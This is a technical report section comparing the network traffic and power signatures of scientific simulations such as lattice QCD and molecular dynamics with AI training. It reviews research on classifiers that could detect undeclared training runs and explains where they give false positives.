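Most programs generate configurations with hybrid Monte Carlo. The program gives every link a random momentum and then moves the gluon field in small steps, much as a molecular dynamics program moves atoms. Each step requires the force on every link, and computing the quarks' contribution to that force requires solving the Dirac equations, usually more than once because quarks have different masses. After a series of steps, called a trajectory, the program adds up the energy of the whole lattice and uses it in a random test that accepts or rejects the new configuration.

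The next table estimates these cycles for the 1,024 GPUs with 32⁴ sites each, which together hold the proposed 128³ × 512 lattice. The estimates use the domain-wall code's speed for one copy of the field and assume 1,000 iterations per solve, two solves per force update and 100 force updates per trajectory. They also assume that the solver takes 60% of the running time, as Mazur and colleagues found for typical HISQ runs. The last column counts only the solver's messages.

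| Cycle | Duration | Data sent per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One application of the Dirac operator | 0.55 ms | 12.6 MB |
| Solver iteration | 1.2 ms | 25 MB |
| Full solve | 1.2 s | 25 GB |
| Force update | 3.9 s | 50 GB |
| Trajectory | 6.5 minutes | 5 TB |

A full solve takes about a second and a force update takes a few seconds, both within the 0.84 to 33 second range of the training iterations described earlier. Each GPU sends 25 GB per solve, similar to the 30 GB per iteration in the example of training an 8-billion-parameter model. Data volume therefore can't rule out training here, although it worked well for the other simulations.

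A port counter read once a second would show more than 20 GB/s during the two solves, then a lower rate for about a second and a half while the program calculated forces and updated the links. This would repeat every four seconds. The rate would stay above zero because these calculations also need data from neighbouring blocks. An observer could easily mistake this traffic for that of a training job that exchanges gradients during the backward pass.

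Finer measurements would reveal differences from training. Within a solve, the halo exchange repeats about 1,700 times per second, and two tiny reductions follow every second exchange. Micro-batches in training repeat only about five to 30 times per second in the examples above. The solves also differ in length, because lighter quarks need more iterations. Mazur and colleagues' program updates different parts of the force at three different intervals, so long and short solves would alternate in a more complicated order than the estimate suggests.

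Published timings vary widely. On a small lattice of 24³ × 48 sites, Clark, Joo and colleagues reduced the time per multigrid solve from 0.24 to 0.15 seconds, after a setup that took 5 to 13 seconds. On a lattice of 64³ × 128 sites, Grebe's solver needed 13 outer iterations of about 3 seconds each on four CPU nodes of Perlmutter. *Review on Algorithms for dynamical fermions* estimates that a trajectory on a lattice 192 sites wide requires about 1,000 node-hours on A100s. With perfect scaling, that would take about an hour on 1,000 nodes.

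## Experiments that identify programs from their messages

Two lines of research have tried to work out what a parallel job is doing from the messages it sends. Between 2010 and 2013, computer scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Davis classified scientific programs to catch misuse of supercomputers. More recently, cloud companies have analysed the traffic of AI training to find faults in their networks. The first had no modern AI training in its data and the second had no simulations, so neither tested whether an observer can tell simulations from AI training.

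### Catching misuse of supercomputers

A supercomputing centre grants computing time for a stated purpose but can't easily check how a job uses it. A program's name is weak evidence, because the user can change it. In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) asked whether a centre could recognise programs by their communication instead.

The data came from the laboratory's supercomputing centre, where a tool called IPM logged the calls that programs made to the MPI library. Each log entry gives the type of call, the sender, the receiver, the number of bytes and how often the call was repeated. IPM runs inside the program, so it records details that a network switch can't, such as whether a message was part of a broadcast. Recording the time of each call would have slowed the programs too much, so the logs leave it out, and the classifiers couldn't use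 the timing of messages.

Peisert trained four kinds of classifier on ten runs, nine of which used 64 processors, and tested them on runs that used 256. The first attempt, which described each processor separately (for example, by the share of the other processors it sent messages to), failed for most programs. None of the classifiers recognised any of the 256 processors running Cactus, a simulator of general relativity. One classifier mistook Cactus and three other programs mainly for MHD2D, the only program in the training data run on 256 processors. This classifier may have learned to recognise the size of a job instead of the program.

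Peisert offers a different explanation, that 256 separate descriptions give too much weight to the ordinary ranks. Rank 0 often coordinates the others and behaves distinctively, while rank 1 resembles all the rest. The second attempt described each run with only 12 numbers, which were statistics for ranks 0 and 1 and averages over all ranks. Two of the four classifiers then identified eight of nine runs, leaving out a program that had no training example. The test was small, and three of the nine runs were the same program with different settings.

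### Comparing graphs and calls

For *Network-Theoretic Classification of Parallel Computation Patterns* (2012), Whalen, Engle and colleagues collected 328 logs from 19 programs, run with 8 to 2,048 ranks. They drew each run as a graph, with a point for each rank and a line between any two ranks that exchanged messages. If two runs of the same program differ only in their number of ranks, the smaller graph might fit exactly inside the larger one.

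This test never matched runs of two different programs, but it matched only 26.6% of the pairs of runs from the same program. One reason is that the same program can communicate differently with different input. For example, the graph of NAMD, a molecular dynamics program, changed with the arrangement of the molecules. Many programs also perform an all-to-all at some point, which connects every rank to every other and hides any other structure in the graph.

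Counting small patterns of four ranks worked better. It recognised up to 79.0% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 2.3% of the others, but took days to run. The best method compared the types of calls each rank made, without using the graph. For example, rank 1 might make 15 sends, 20 receives and 5 barriers (calls that wait for all ranks) in one run, and 18, 19 and 4 in another. Under a statistical test, differences this small could be due to chance, so the two ranks match. If about half of the ranks in the smaller run have a match, the method classifies both runs as the same program.

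The method took less than two minutes, recognised 92.3% of matching pairs and wrongly matched 0.5% of the others. However, a false match becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. If an operator compares an unknown run with one run from each of the 19 programs, 18 of the comparisons could give a false match, and the probability of at least one is about 9%, assuming the errors are independent. The method also relies on the names of the calls, which flow records do not contain.

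### Twenty-nine programs

In *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) used machine learning on a larger collection of 1,681 logs from 29 programs. Their classifiers assigned each log entry to a program using the sender, receiver, type of call, number of bytes and number of repetitions.

They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of entries assigned to a program that really came from it and the share of the program's entries that the classifier found. The average score was 80.7% for a simple method that treats the five features as unrelated, 88.1% for a Bayesian network that accounts for links between them, and 88.3% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The table lists programs that belong to the families of simulation described above or use similar methods.

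| Program | Field | Ranks | F1, Bayesian network | F1, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fvCAM | Atmosphere | 64 | 92.3% | 95.7% |
| MILC | Lattice QCD | 64 to 1,024 | 92.2% | 94.0% |
| NAMD | Molecular dynamics | 32 to 128 | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| PMEMD | Molecular dynamics | 64 to 256 | 80.1% | 77.3% |
| VASP | Materials | 1 to 256 | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| PARATEC | Materials | 1 to 256 | 72.3% | 72.8% |

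Most errors involved programs that perform the same kind of computation or use the same library. The classifier had the most trouble with PARATEC, recognising only 63.1% of its entries. It assigned 11% of the missed entries to VASP, another materials program that relies on Fourier transforms. Whalen and colleagues expected much better results if the classifier had to name only the type of computation, but they did not test this. Their expectation matters for monitoring AI because an inspector needs to know whether a job is training, not which program it is.

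The scores are weak evidence of how the classifiers would handle a new problem size or rank count. Whalen and colleagues pooled entries from runs of different sizes, took a sample and divided it into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth. Entries from the same run could therefore appear in both the training and test data. So could exact copies, because the researchers repeated some entries to balance the programs. In a small test closer to real monitoring conditions, Peisert trained mainly on runs with 64 processors and tested on runs with 256.

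### What followed

Later researchers mostly used other data. *Taxonomist*, for example, classified programs using 721 measurements of each node's processor, memory and network. Jakobsche, Lachiche and colleagues (2021) needed only one measurement in *An Execution Fingerprint Dictionary for HPC Application Recognition*. They averaged it between 60 and 120 seconds after a job started, rounded the result and looked it up in a table of known programs.

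Jakobsche and colleagues tested 11 programs, mostly benchmarks, on four or 32 nodes. The best measurements were of memory and identified every run, but counters on the network card also achieved F1 scores of 95% to 96%. Crude totals of traffic can therefore distinguish a few known programs running familiar problems. The method did worse on problem sizes or programs missing from its table, both of which a monitor looking for undeclared AI training would often encounter.

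*Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) cites Peisert's fingerprinting as earlier work, but classifies programs by their executable files instead of their behaviour. Researchers still collect message statistics to make programs faster. For example, *Leveraging Caliper and Benchpark to Analyze MPI Communication Patterns* (2025) records message sizes, senders and receivers for each phase that programmers mark in the code, such as a halo exchange. Researchers could train a new classifier on such data.

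### Reading a training job from flow records

LLMPrism, published in 2025, comes from a cloud platform that trains language models for its customers. The operator can't look inside a customer's program to find out why it is slow, so LLMPrism uses flow records to reconstruct the program's timeline in three stages.

LLMPrism first works out which GPUs belong to the same job. GPUs that exchange data, directly or through others, form a cluster. A job can produce several separate clusters because some of its traffic stays inside the servers. Suppose 128 servers each have eight GPUs, and each GPU communicates over the network only with GPUs in the same position in other servers. The flow records then show eight clusters of 128 GPUs, which LLMPrism merges because they occupy the same servers. Port counters can't separate traffic by job. On the system described in *SAKURAONE*, for example, a six-node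 job inflated the switch readings for another job.

The second stage labels each pair of GPUs that exchange data as either data-parallel or pipeline-parallel. Messages between two pipeline stages usually all have the same size, whereas a data-parallel exchange sends gradients in pieces of several sizes. LLMPrism divides the flows into iterations by looking for changes in the time between them, then counts the different sizes in each iteration. It labels the pair pipeline-parallel if there is normally just one size, and data-parallel otherwise.

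Missing or inaccurate records can produce wrong labels, so LLMPrism then corrects the labels using the fact that data-parallel GPUs form groups. If GPUs A and B are in the same group, and so are B and C, then A and C must be too. Suppose four GPUs exchange gradients around a ring and LLMPrism has mislabelled one of the four links. The other three links still connect all four GPUs, so LLMPrism changes the fourth link's label to data-parallel.

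The third stage builds the timeline. GPUs exchange gradients at the end of each iteration, so the end of each burst of data-parallel traffic marks the end of an iteration. Comparing these times across GPUs and iterations shows where the job slowed down.

In a test on five jobs with 1,024 GPUs each, one minute of data was enough to label 96.00% of pairs correctly without the correction and 100% with it. The reconstructed timelines had an error below 0.3%. The amount of evidence in a minute varies widely, from 71 iterations of the Llama 8B job on Alps to fewer than two of DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs.

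These results are strong for diagnosing training jobs, but LLMPrism's evaluation used only language model training. LLMPrism "recognises" a training job only in the sense that it identifies which GPUs work together on a platform where the operator already knows that customers are training models, and neither of its two labels means "not training".

### The same idea with less data

*SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can be inferred from network traffic without knowing which GPUs communicate. The system runs on a cloud with more than 40,000 GPUs, mostly with one network card per GPU. It reads each card's throughput once a second and calculates which frequencies are present in the traffic over time.

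GPUs in the same position in different copies of a model send their bursts in the same rhythm, so the software groups GPUs with similar burst frequencies. The groups should be about equal in size, and no group may contain two GPUs from the same server. The size of a group gives the number of copies of the model. For example, if 512 GPUs form 64 groups of eight, there are eight copies, each spread over 64 GPUs. Small delays between the bursts show the order of the pipeline stages.

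Liu and colleagues use the inferred structure of a job to decide which connections to test for faults. For a job with 2,048 cards, this reduced a round of tests from 34 minutes to 25 seconds. Over six months and more than two million training tasks, the system detected network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall. These figures measure fault detection, not how often the system inferred a job's structure correctly.

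They acknowledge that the inference may be wrong for customers whose jobs don't follow the usual training pattern, such as those only debugging communication software, and suggest letting these customers turn the tests off. A wrong inference leads the cloud company to run unnecessary network tests or skip needed ones. If a regulator used the same inference to find undeclared training, the owner of a simulation might have to explain a job wrongly identified as training.

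### Why the two lines have not met

The Berkeley programs came from fields such as astrophysics, fusion and materials science, and none of the 29 trained a neural network. Modern AI training would be difficult to add to this kind of dataset because the classifiers relied on logs of MPI calls, and training on GPUs usually uses other libraries, such as NCCL, for large transfers.

Researchers have combined scientific and AI training traffic on one simulated network to study how jobs slow each other down, not to identify them. *Study of Workload Interference with Intelligent Routing on Dragonfly* (2024) combines several scientific patterns with the all-reduces of CosmoFlow, as Wang and colleagues did. For detection based on power rather than network traffic, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded training, inference and 25 non-AI workloads in one dataset.

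*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists network traffic among the data that workload classification could use. In *SigmaTrace*, Baydamirli and Unat (2026) present a tool that can record this traffic in the same form for simulations and training jobs, because it logs transfers at a software layer beneath both MPI and NCCL. The logging slowed communication by less than 2% on 1,024 GPUs. The tool must run alongside the customer's program, so it is better suited to building a research dataset than to monitoring customers who don't cooperate.

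### LLMPrism's rules applied to simulations

Without such an experiment, the best available evidence comes from applying LLMPrism's rules by hand. The results below are inferred rather than measured, and they assume that each flow record covers one message and that the software ignores the tiny messages of global reductions.

LLMPrism's first stage would work as intended, but its labels would cause problems. A halo exchange connects each GPU to its neighbours, and through them to the rest of the simulation, so LLMPrism would correctly find one job. An ensemble of independent simulations would appear as many small jobs, unless several shared the same servers.

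In GROMACS, a rank sends coordinates to a neighbour and gets back forces that take up the same number of bytes, so LLMPrism would label the pair pipeline-parallel. In LAMMPS, two neighbours each send the other the positions of their boundary atoms and get forces back. If one has slightly more boundary atoms than the other, these messages come in two sizes, and LLMPrism would label the pair data-parallel, even though the two programs do much the same thing.

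| Traffic | Message sizes between two GPUs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| GROMACS halo, between updates of the neighbour list | One | Pipeline-parallel |
| LAMMPS halo, with forces returned | Usually two | Data-parallel |
| Lattice QCD halo, one precision | One | Pipeline-parallel |
| Lattice QCD halo, mixed precision | Two or more | Data-parallel |
| FFT transpose on an evenly divided grid | One | Pipeline-parallel |

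The way the network records flows could also change how LLMPrism classifies a pair of ranks. In the 23-million-atom GROMACS run, a step takes 241 microseconds, and a rank might send 72 kB to one neighbour in each step. If each record covered 10 milliseconds instead of one message, it would contain either 41 messages (about 2.95 MB) or 42 (about 3.02 MB). Because the records would have two different sizes, LLMPrism would now classify the pair as data-parallel.

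LLMPrism would mislabel an FFT transpose by itself as pipeline parallelism. With slabs on 16 GPUs, each GPU exchanges equal-sized blocks with all 15 others, so LLMPrism would label all 120 pairs pipeline-parallel. A real pipeline stage exchanges activations with only the stages before and after it, so checking the number of partners would expose the error, but the labelling rule uses only message sizes.

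In a full GROMACS simulation, the correction makes the result worse. In the 64-GPU example above, 16 GPUs handle the PME grid. Neighbouring slabs exchange about 440 kB where their grids overlap, in addition to the 111 kB transpose blocks. LLMPrism would label these 16 neighbouring pairs data-parallel because they have two message sizes. The pairs connect all 16 GPUs in a ring, so the correction would relabel the other 104 pairs as data-parallel too. LLMPrism would report a data-parallel group of 16 GPUs, with pipeline links among the remaining 48. An engineer might notice that three quarters of the GPUs never exchange gradients, which would be odd for a model with 16 copies.

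An operator has a better chance of recognising a simulation from the timeline. If LLMPrism labels every pair as pipeline-parallel, it has no data-parallel bursts to mark where iterations end. If it treats the PME traffic as a gradient exchange, it might find one-millisecond iterations, far shorter than any of the training iterations described earlier. The operator could add a rule to reject such results.

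That rule would not catch lattice QCD. In the estimate for 1,024 GPUs, its traffic repeats every four seconds, with two heavy bursts from the solver and a quieter period. With mixed precision, LLMPrism could label the traffic data-parallel and report four-second iterations, which would be normal for training.

The once-a-second method of Liu and colleagues could make the same mistake. All 1,024 GPUs in the lattice simulation would have nearly the same traffic rhythm, but the method allows only one network card per server in each group. With eight cards in each of 128 servers, it would probably form eight groups of 128 cards and report 128 copies of a model, each on one eight-GPU server. The training run on 504 B200 GPUs described earlier had a similar layout.

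## Training detectors tested on other periodic loads

The flow-record methods above could mistake some simulations for training. Three detectors built for AI governance in 2026 instead use electrical power or on-chip counters, which network traffic affects only indirectly, mainly through dips in power while accelerators wait. One of the three teams tested its classifiers on simulated repeating loads that were not training, and the classifiers flagged nearly every trace. No team tested a scientific simulation running on several nodes.

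### How communication shows up in power

An H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load and about 100 when idle. When a training job stops calculating to exchange gradients, the power draw of all its GPUs can drop at about the same time. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates that 100,000 H100s switching together between full load and idle would change grid demand by 67 megawatts. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) attributes such swings to "exposed" communication, which does not overlap with computation. Communication that does overlap may cause no dip, so a power meter detects pauses in computation rather than the network traffic itself.

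Dips in power can have other causes. OLCF, the American computing centre that ran Summit, reports that the machine's power could change by as much as 7 megawatts in less than a minute, and that large parallel programs could cause swings of several megawatts many times in one job. In *Minos*, Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the GPU power of LSMS, a materials program that uses the GPU only to invert matrices and does everything else on the CPU. The GPU alternated between short bursts above its rated power and long periods near idle. Each iteration took tens of seconds, about as long as a DeepSeek-V3 training iteration. An observer who saw only the dips could not tell whether a GPU was waiting for the network or for a CPU.

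### Recognising scientific programs by their power

Peisert had earlier classified programs by their messages. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) used power instead. They put a single meter on the power supply to a rack of 36 CPU nodes and recorded the current 120 times per second. They ran 12 benchmark programs that imitate scientific codes, 50 times each, and trained a random forest to identify the program from eight seconds of data. Two programs finished too quickly to classify.

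Six of the other ten had F1 scores of 0.89 or more, three of them perfect. The classifier did worst on CG, a conjugate gradient solver, recognising only 3% of its samples. It often confused CG with EP, a program whose ranks work almost independently. The two would look very different on the network, because conjugate gradient needs messages in every iteration. But both drew nearly constant current, so the frequent messages left no pattern the classifier could use.

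Each program used the same input in every run, which made the task easier than real monitoring. When Copos and Peisert added traces together to imitate several jobs sharing the rack, average accuracy fell, although one program remained recognisable with ten others running.

Power levels are no more reliable for separating science from AI. Jain and colleagues grouped GPU programs by how often their power reached each level relative to the GPU's rated limit, ignoring the order of the readings. LAMMPS fell into the same group as training for ResNet-50, an image classifier, although the two were the least alike in that group. The lattice QCD program MILC fell into the low-power group when run with a tiny lattice, but with a larger lattice it joined the middle group, which included training for a language model with 7 billion parameters. MILC was the closest match for a mixture-of-experts language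 model serving requests. Jain and colleagues designed the grouping to predict how programs respond to lower clock speeds, not to detect training. A training detector would also need other information, such as the timing of power changes.

### Following a cadence that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham propose measuring a whole facility's power with a meter that the operator doesn't control. Their detector looks for the regular alternation between computation and communication. They tested it on simulated power traces. In these, a training job draws high power for 55 to 80% of each iteration and about 30% less for the rest. The job completes 0.5 to 1.5 iterations per second, the same range assumed in the power-grid oscillation study mentioned earlier.

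A simple detector would look for a peak at one frequency, but the cadence of a real job drifts, for example when a GPU overheats. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a Viterbi tracker, a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It has five steps:

1. Take five minutes of readings, subtract the average, and cut them into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
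2. For each frame, use a Fourier transform to measure the strength of the power fluctuations at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Divide each strength by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. A typical frequency then scores 0, and one that is 20 times as strong scores about 3.
4. Choose one frequency in each frame so that the total score is as high as possible, after subtracting 1 for every step to a neighbouring frequency between frames.
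5. Divide the total by the number of frames and report training if the result exceeds a threshold.

If a training job slows down enough to move its peak to the next frequency on the list, following the peak loses 1 point but gains 3 in the new frame, so the best path follows it. Random fluctuations also produce strong frequencies, but these jump around so much that a path would lose too many points following them. In one example, a trace of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91. The program doesn't have to check all of the roughly 10^49 possible paths, because in each frame it keeps only the best path to each of the 23 frequencies.

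Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of traces without a large training job exceeded it. The tracker detected every training job when the cadence drifted slightly or not at all, and 96% at the largest drift they tried. A test for a fixed peak detected 98% without drift but only 23% with moderate drift. The tracker needs at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, it detected 33% of the jobs.

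The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to a simulated facility that mainly runs inference, with a few small training jobs in the background. It does not measure how often the tracker would flag a scientific simulation. The search range also leaves out most of the real training jobs compared earlier. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. This would also bring more of the slow cycles in simulations into the search.

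### Five loads that were not training

Kimpson and colleagues built three classifiers to find out what else could trigger a detector. Two draw on a set of eight measurements of how regular a trace is, including the tracker's score. The first adds up seven of them after standardising, and the second combines all eight by logistic regression. The third classifier is a random forest that uses the shape of the power trace. All three separated training from inference perfectly when each workload ran without background jobs.

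They then set each classifier's threshold to give 1% false positives on inference and tested it on other simulated loads, using 200 five-minute traces of each. The table shows how often each classifier labelled the five non-training loads as training.

| Load | How the trace was simulated | Sum | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps whose updates the program discards | Same as training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
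| Gradient calculation without the optimiser | Training with a dip of about 5% instead of 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Repeating program unrelated to machine learning | Training with half-second ramps between high and low power | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Power controller | Square wave, 0.4 cycles per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inference requests in a regular cycle | Inference rising and falling by half, 0.9 cycles per second | 100% | 100% | 100% |

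The third load is the closest to a scientific simulation, but its trace came from the training model with smoother transitions, not from a scientific program, so the classifiers unsurprisingly flagged it. The first two loads are also variations on training. The last two are better evidence because they did not start from the training model, and the classifiers still flagged every trace. The test therefore shows that a slow, regular cycle is enough to trigger these classifiers, but it doesn't show which real simulations have one.

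For a training job with an irregular cadence, the sum flagged 59% of traces and logistic regression 47%, while the random forest flagged them all. The sum and logistic regression were therefore more likely to flag the unrelated program than this training job.

The controller in the fourth row has a real counterpart in the A100's power management. On a single card, Kimpson and colleagues measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second from it whenever the load varied. They expect this to matter less on large clusters. If the controllers of 10,000 cards oscillate independently, their combined swing is only about 100 times that of one card, whereas synchronised training produces a swing 10,000 times that of one card. The swing from a tightly coupled simulation would not become relatively small in this way, because its ranks wait for one another and their dips can coincide, as they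 do in training.

Other equipment oscillates too. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes an oscillation of 10 to 11 cycles per second from a facility's backup power units, and one of 14.7 to 14.8 that lasted about two hours in a region with many data centres. Both are far above the tracker's range, but a fast oscillation can look like a slow one if the readings are too far apart. For example, a meter that took two instantaneous readings per second, with no filter to remove fast changes, would show 14.7 cycles per second as 0.7, which is within the range.

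Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could list the known oscillations of each facility's equipment, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their detectors. A similar list for simulations would be harder to maintain, because their cadence changes with the number of GPUs, the time step and the machine.

### Why a better classifier may not help

Kimpson and colleagues also argue that some false positives are unavoidable. If AI training and another load produce the same power traces equally often, a detector that uses only those traces must flag both at the same rate, even if its classifier is trained further. For example, a detector that catches 96% of the AI training will also flag 96% of the other load.

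More detailed measurements do not always solve the problem either. The meter records only power, which is the number of operations per second multiplied by the energy per operation, so the same reading could come from many operations that each use little energy or fewer that each use more. More frequent readings would not expose the program that discards its updates, because it performs the same operations as training.

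The argument is sound, but it applies only if the traces are the same. A program that runs full training steps and discards the results meets this condition. A climate or molecular simulation performs different operations, so its power draw could differ from that of training in the shape or regularity of the cycle, or in faster fluctuations. Only measurements can show whether those differences are large enough for a detector to use.

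How much of the difference a meter can detect depends on its location. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, a GPU's power can change within microseconds, but its power supply smooths the current, so a change at the facility level takes roughly 50 milliseconds. This smoothing would hide the steps of GROMACS and the halo exchanges of lattice QCD, which can repeat more than a thousand times per second.

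Of the lattice simulation's fluctuations, only the 3.9-second cycle of solves and force calculations (0.26 cycles per second) could remain. That is slightly below the tracker's range, but a cycle with abrupt changes also produces fluctuations at multiples of its frequency. Two of these, at 0.51 and 0.77 cycles per second, are within the range, as are some of the climate cycles estimated earlier. Whether the tracker would flag the simulation depends on how much the GPUs' power changes between the solves and the rest of the work.

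### Measurements on one to eight GPUs

The other two detectors used real measurements instead of simulated ones. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and took about 10 million readings per second. They recorded 930 five-second traces: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI workloads. A random forest first classified each trace as AI or non-AI, then classified the AI traces as training or inference. It was right for 97% of the traces, including those from language models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% with only one in every 256 readings, but even that is far more readings than a facility meter would provide.

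The 25 non-AI workloads were mostly single operations, such as sorting numbers or copying memory, and one was an idle GPU. Three are typical building blocks of scientific programs: two types of fast Fourier transform and sparse matrix-vector multiplication, as in conjugate gradient. Some others, such as convolution, are common in neural networks.

Each workload ran in a continuous loop, so a non-AI trace usually contained a single repeated operation, while training alternated between several phases. Gargiulo and Kulp found the optimiser update especially easy to recognise because memory speed limits the calculation, which lowers the GPU's power draw. Complete simulations also alternate between operations, such as the force calculations and Fourier transforms in GROMACS. High accuracy on the separate operations does not show that the classifier would correctly classify a program that combines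 them.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine built-in Nvidia GPU counters every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their data include 185 runs unrelated to machine learning. Of these, 65 were scientific programs, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many bodies attracting one another, and the rest were mostly cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle GPUs. The false-positive rate in the baseline test was 3.06%.

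This rate also covers 352 inference runs, so it does not measure performance on scientific programs alone. If it applied equally to all 537 non-training runs, about 16 of them would be false positives. The classifier could have flagged none of the scientific runs, or as many as a quarter of them if all 16 false positives were scientific.

Rahman and Tajdari used single nodes with at most eight GPUs, so none of their programs had to wait for data from another node. This matters because power fluctuates differently in larger jobs. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares traces of fine-tuning on one node with a trace from a rack of H100 nodes. Fluctuations of 0.2 to 1 cycle per second accounted for less than 4% of the variance in power on one node but 30% in the rack. The rack trace is limited evidence because it lasted only 152 seconds, but Kimpson and colleagues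 also saw weak fluctuations on a single A100, where power changed by only a few watts per iteration, out of about 370.

They therefore used simulated traces of a whole facility and plan to repeat the test with real training on many GPUs. The training part of their model follows published measurements, but they have not checked the inference part against real traces. A test of false positives would also need real simulations on many nodes, measured in the same way.

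Some suitable data may already exist. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (2023) examined the power use of both simulations and machine learning on Perlmutter. *Revealing power, energy and thermal dynamics of a 200PF pre-exascale supercomputer* covers more than 840,000 jobs on Summit, with readings from all 4,626 nodes once per second throughout 2020. One reading per second is too slow for the Viterbi tracker but matches the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari read their counters.

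## How the traffic compares at the scale of compute thresholds

The jobs described so far differ by a factor of nearly 100,000 in the length of their main cycle and by about 1,000 in how much data they send to other nodes. Training and simulation jobs don't separate cleanly on either measure. The table compares the jobs at the sizes researchers ran or modelled. An *m* marks a measurement, a documented setting or a direct conversion of a measured speed, and an *e* marks an estimate. The bandwidth column gives the average rate at which each accelerator sends data to other nodes.

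| Job | Main cycle | Other cycles | Message size | Partners per rank | Average bandwidth | Share of time communicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense training: Llama 8B, 16 GPUs | 0.84 s (e) | Checkpoints, interval varies | 13–27 MB in a larger run (m) | 2 in a ring (m) | 9 GB/s (e) | Up to 55% in production jobs (m) |
| Mixture-of-experts training: DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 GPUs | 23 s (m) | Micro-batch, 0.18 s (e) | 7 MB (e) | 63 (m) | 17–33 GB/s (e) | 40–60% before tuning (m) |
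| GROMACS without PME, 1,152 GPUs | 0.24 ms (m) | Neighbour search, 48 ms (m) | 49–72 kB (e) | 6 (m) | 1 GB/s (e) | About 70% in smaller runs, with dependent forces (m) |
| LAMMPS with the smallest DPA4C network, 1,024 GPUs | 0.27 s (m) | Snapshots, interval varies | 1.7–2.0 MB (e) | 6 (m) | 0.03 GB/s (e) | At most 20% with another force field (m) |
| SCREAM, 32,768 GPUs | 18 ms (e) | Tracers, 109 ms; physics, 217 ms (e) | 0.3 MB (e) | Up to 8 (e) | 0.2 GB/s (e) | Not reported |
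| Lattice QCD, domain-wall quarks | 1.2 ms (e) | Solve, 1.2 s; force update, 3.9 s (e) | 1.6 MB (e) | 8 (m) | 22.5 GB/s during a solve (m) | Port about 90% full during a solve (m) |

The rate for DeepSeek-V3 can be calculated from its batch of 33.6 million tokens, spread over 1,024 GPUs. Sending a token to eight experts, as 7,168 two-byte numbers each, takes about 115 kB, and an iteration contains 232 such exchanges. That comes to about 870 GB per GPU in a 23-second iteration. Seven eighths of it leaves the node, or 33 GB/s per GPU. Software that avoids sending the same token to the same node twice could halve that rate.

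The last column is only a rough guide, because the sources define communication time differently. The GROMACS figure, for example, includes calculations that have to wait for the halo.

Fan and colleagues, by contrast, describe transfers in scientific computing as typically hundreds of megabytes to tens of gigabytes, which would make them at least as large as those in training. They are describing collectives on CPU clusters and give no measurements. Their description may fit programs that gather whole fields of data, but the routine messages of the four simulations here are all 2 MB or smaller, except when lattice programs process several copies of the field at once.

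### How each pattern grows

Most of these figures come from jobs much smaller than 10,000 accelerators. The next table shows how each pattern grows under weak scaling on *P* accelerators. The FFT rows assume that GROMACS reserves a quarter of the accelerators for PME and divides the grid into pencils.

| Quantity | Growth | 64 | 1,024 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROMACS halo: data per rank and step | Constant | 360 kB | 360 kB | 360 kB |
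| FFT: size of one message | Falls as 1/√*P* | 442 kB | 131 kB | 37 kB |
| FFT: messages per rank and step | Rises as √*P* | 12 | 60 | 196 |
| Global reduction: rounds | log₂ *P* | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Ring all-reduce: data sent, relative to the array | 2(*P* − 1)/*P* | 1.97 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Ring all-reduce: rounds | 2(*P* − 1) | 126 | 2,046 | 19,998 |

A halo depends only on the size and shape of a rank's own block, so adding more blocks to the simulation doesn't change it. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues found in *LLAMP* that two programs under weak scaling, the hydrodynamics code LULESH and the conjugate gradient benchmark HPCG, tolerated about as much network delay on many nodes as on few. MILC and ICON, which ran under strong scaling, tolerated much less as the number of nodes grew.

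In an FFT, the groups that exchange data grow with the job, so each rank cuts the same amount of data into more and smaller pieces. The last column assumes a grid with 1,050 points along each edge, shared by 2,500 GPUs. Its 37 kB messages are well below the 100 kB at which the fixed delay equals the transfer time, so latency limits them. The grid could not be divided into slabs, because it has only 1,050 layers for 2,500 GPUs. Messages in a mixture-of-experts model's all-to-all need not shrink as the job grows, because the developer chooses how many GPUs share the experts and can keep each group at 64 while adding more groups.

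The time a global reduction takes grows slowly with the number of nodes, but a solver performs reductions in every iteration. On 2,500 nodes with four GPUs each, a reduction takes 12 rounds between nodes, or 48 microseconds at 4 microseconds per round. In the lattice example, two reductions would take about 8% of a solver iteration, compared with 5% on 1,024 GPUs.

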